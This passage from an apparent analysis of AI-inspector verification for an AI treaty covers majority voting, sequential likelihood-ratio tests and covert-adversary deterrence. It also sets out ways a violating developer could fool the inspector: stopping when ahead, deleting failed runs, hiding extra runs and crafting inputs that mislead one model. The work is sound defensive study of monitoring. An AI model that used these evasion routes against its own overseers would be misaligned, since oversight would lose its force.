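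Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can even do harm. If the inspector wrongly passes an eighth of violating logs 80% of the time and never passes the rest, a single run again passes 10% of violating logs, but a majority vote over five runs passes 11.8%. The vote reflects what the inspector usually concludes about a set of logs, so if that conclusion is wrong, repetition makes the error more likely.

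The parties could make the errors less alike by having the inspector examine a new random sample of records each time, or by authorizing several different models in the treaty. The auditor-in-a-box proposal suggests choosing among models at random, because an input designed to fool one may not fool the rest. This would help less if the models shared weaknesses, which the parties would have to test for.

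### A series with no fixed length

Sometimes the number of runs can't be known in advance, because the partner may want to continue until the answer is clear or the developer may ask for one more. An ordinary majority rule fails here because the developer will ask to stop when it is ahead. A violator that could stop whenever passes outnumbered failures would succeed 11% of the time, compared with 0.86% under a majority of exactly five runs.

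Statisticians have tests that remain valid whenever the series stops. The partner starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each run by the likelihood ratio of that verdict:

$$\text{pass: } \times\frac{0.95}{0.10}=9.5 \qquad\qquad \text{failure: } \times\frac{0.05}{0.90}=\frac{1}{18}$$

It accepts that the developer complied if the score ever reaches 100. Three passes in a row are enough, since they bring the score to 857. With one failure, the developer needs four passes.

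A violator has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the series lasts. The reason is that its score doesn't grow on average:

$$0.10\times 9.5+0.90\times\tfrac{1}{18}=0.95+0.05=1$$

Suppose the violator reaches 100 with probability *P* and stops there. Its average score is then at least 100*P*. The average can't exceed the starting value of 1, so *P* is at most 1/100. This bound is a case of Ville's inequality, and the actual probability in this example is about 0.1%. A compliant developer needs three or four runs on average, so the test is a small burden.

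The test works with any stopping rule, but only if no runs are omitted. If the developer can delete failures, the score can only rise, and a violator reaches 100 after three passes.

It also requires that a violator's chance of passing stay at 10% on every run, whatever the earlier results. Repeated runs on one borderline log break this condition. If the log passes half the time, the developer reaches 100 more than half the time instead of 1% of the time. The test therefore works better for separate checks, such as new random samples from the logs, than for repeated readings of the same file.

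### When the risk of being caught is enough

None of these measures has to work every time if being caught has serious consequences. Aumann and Lindell call a party *covert* if it is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection, and they think this describes many companies and governments. Their definition includes a *deterrence factor* ε, the minimum probability that the honest side detects an attempt to cheat. In their main protocol, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a program and the other picks one at random to open and check. A party that falsifies one copy is caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. Accepting some risk of undetected cheating makes the protocol much more efficient than one that rules cheating out.

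Suppose a violation is worth *G* to the developer if it succeeds, and getting caught costs *L*. The developer has reason to comply if

$$\varepsilon L>(1-\varepsilon)G$$

A single honest run with *q* = 0.10 gives ε = 0.9, so cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than nine times the loss. If the developer can hide ten independent runs, ε falls to 0.35, and cheating is worthwhile if the gain is just over half the loss.

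Each hidden run risks discovery, perhaps through electricity records or an employee who talks. If each has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of ten is discovered is about 40%. A defence can therefore deter the developer just by forcing it to make more hidden runs, even if some combination of runs would still succeed.

Honest faults weaken deterrence because they look like cheating. Suppose one developer in twenty is a violator that suppresses 90% of its verdicts, and 2% of honest jobs crash. About 30% of missing verdicts then come from honest developers. If a partner punished every missing verdict severely, it would soon wreck the treaty. Excusing them all would deter nobody, so the partner could instead excuse each developer's first missing verdict in a year and investigate the second. Investigations would then affect about 2% of honest developers a year, but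 every violator could also suppress one verdict a year without being investigated.

Aumann and Lindell avoid this problem by requiring that a protocol practically never accuse an honest party, because otherwise anyone caught cheating could blame an anomaly in the protocol. An AI inspector that wrongly fails 5% of compliant developers falls far short of that standard, so an "exceeded" verdict should lead to an investigation and not directly to a penalty. Two signed reports with the same counter number come much closer to meeting it, because no ordinary fault should produce them.

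Such evidence is also useful outside the treaty's two parties. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the covert model so that a party that detects cheating also receives a certificate it can publish to convince others, such as a judge. Two conflicting reports could serve as such a certificate, since anyone can check the signatures. When a verdict is missing, the inspector has signed nothing that could be used this way. The nearest substitute is a neutral witness's signed statement that a run began and that no verdict arrived by the deadline, which proves that the verdict is missing but not why.
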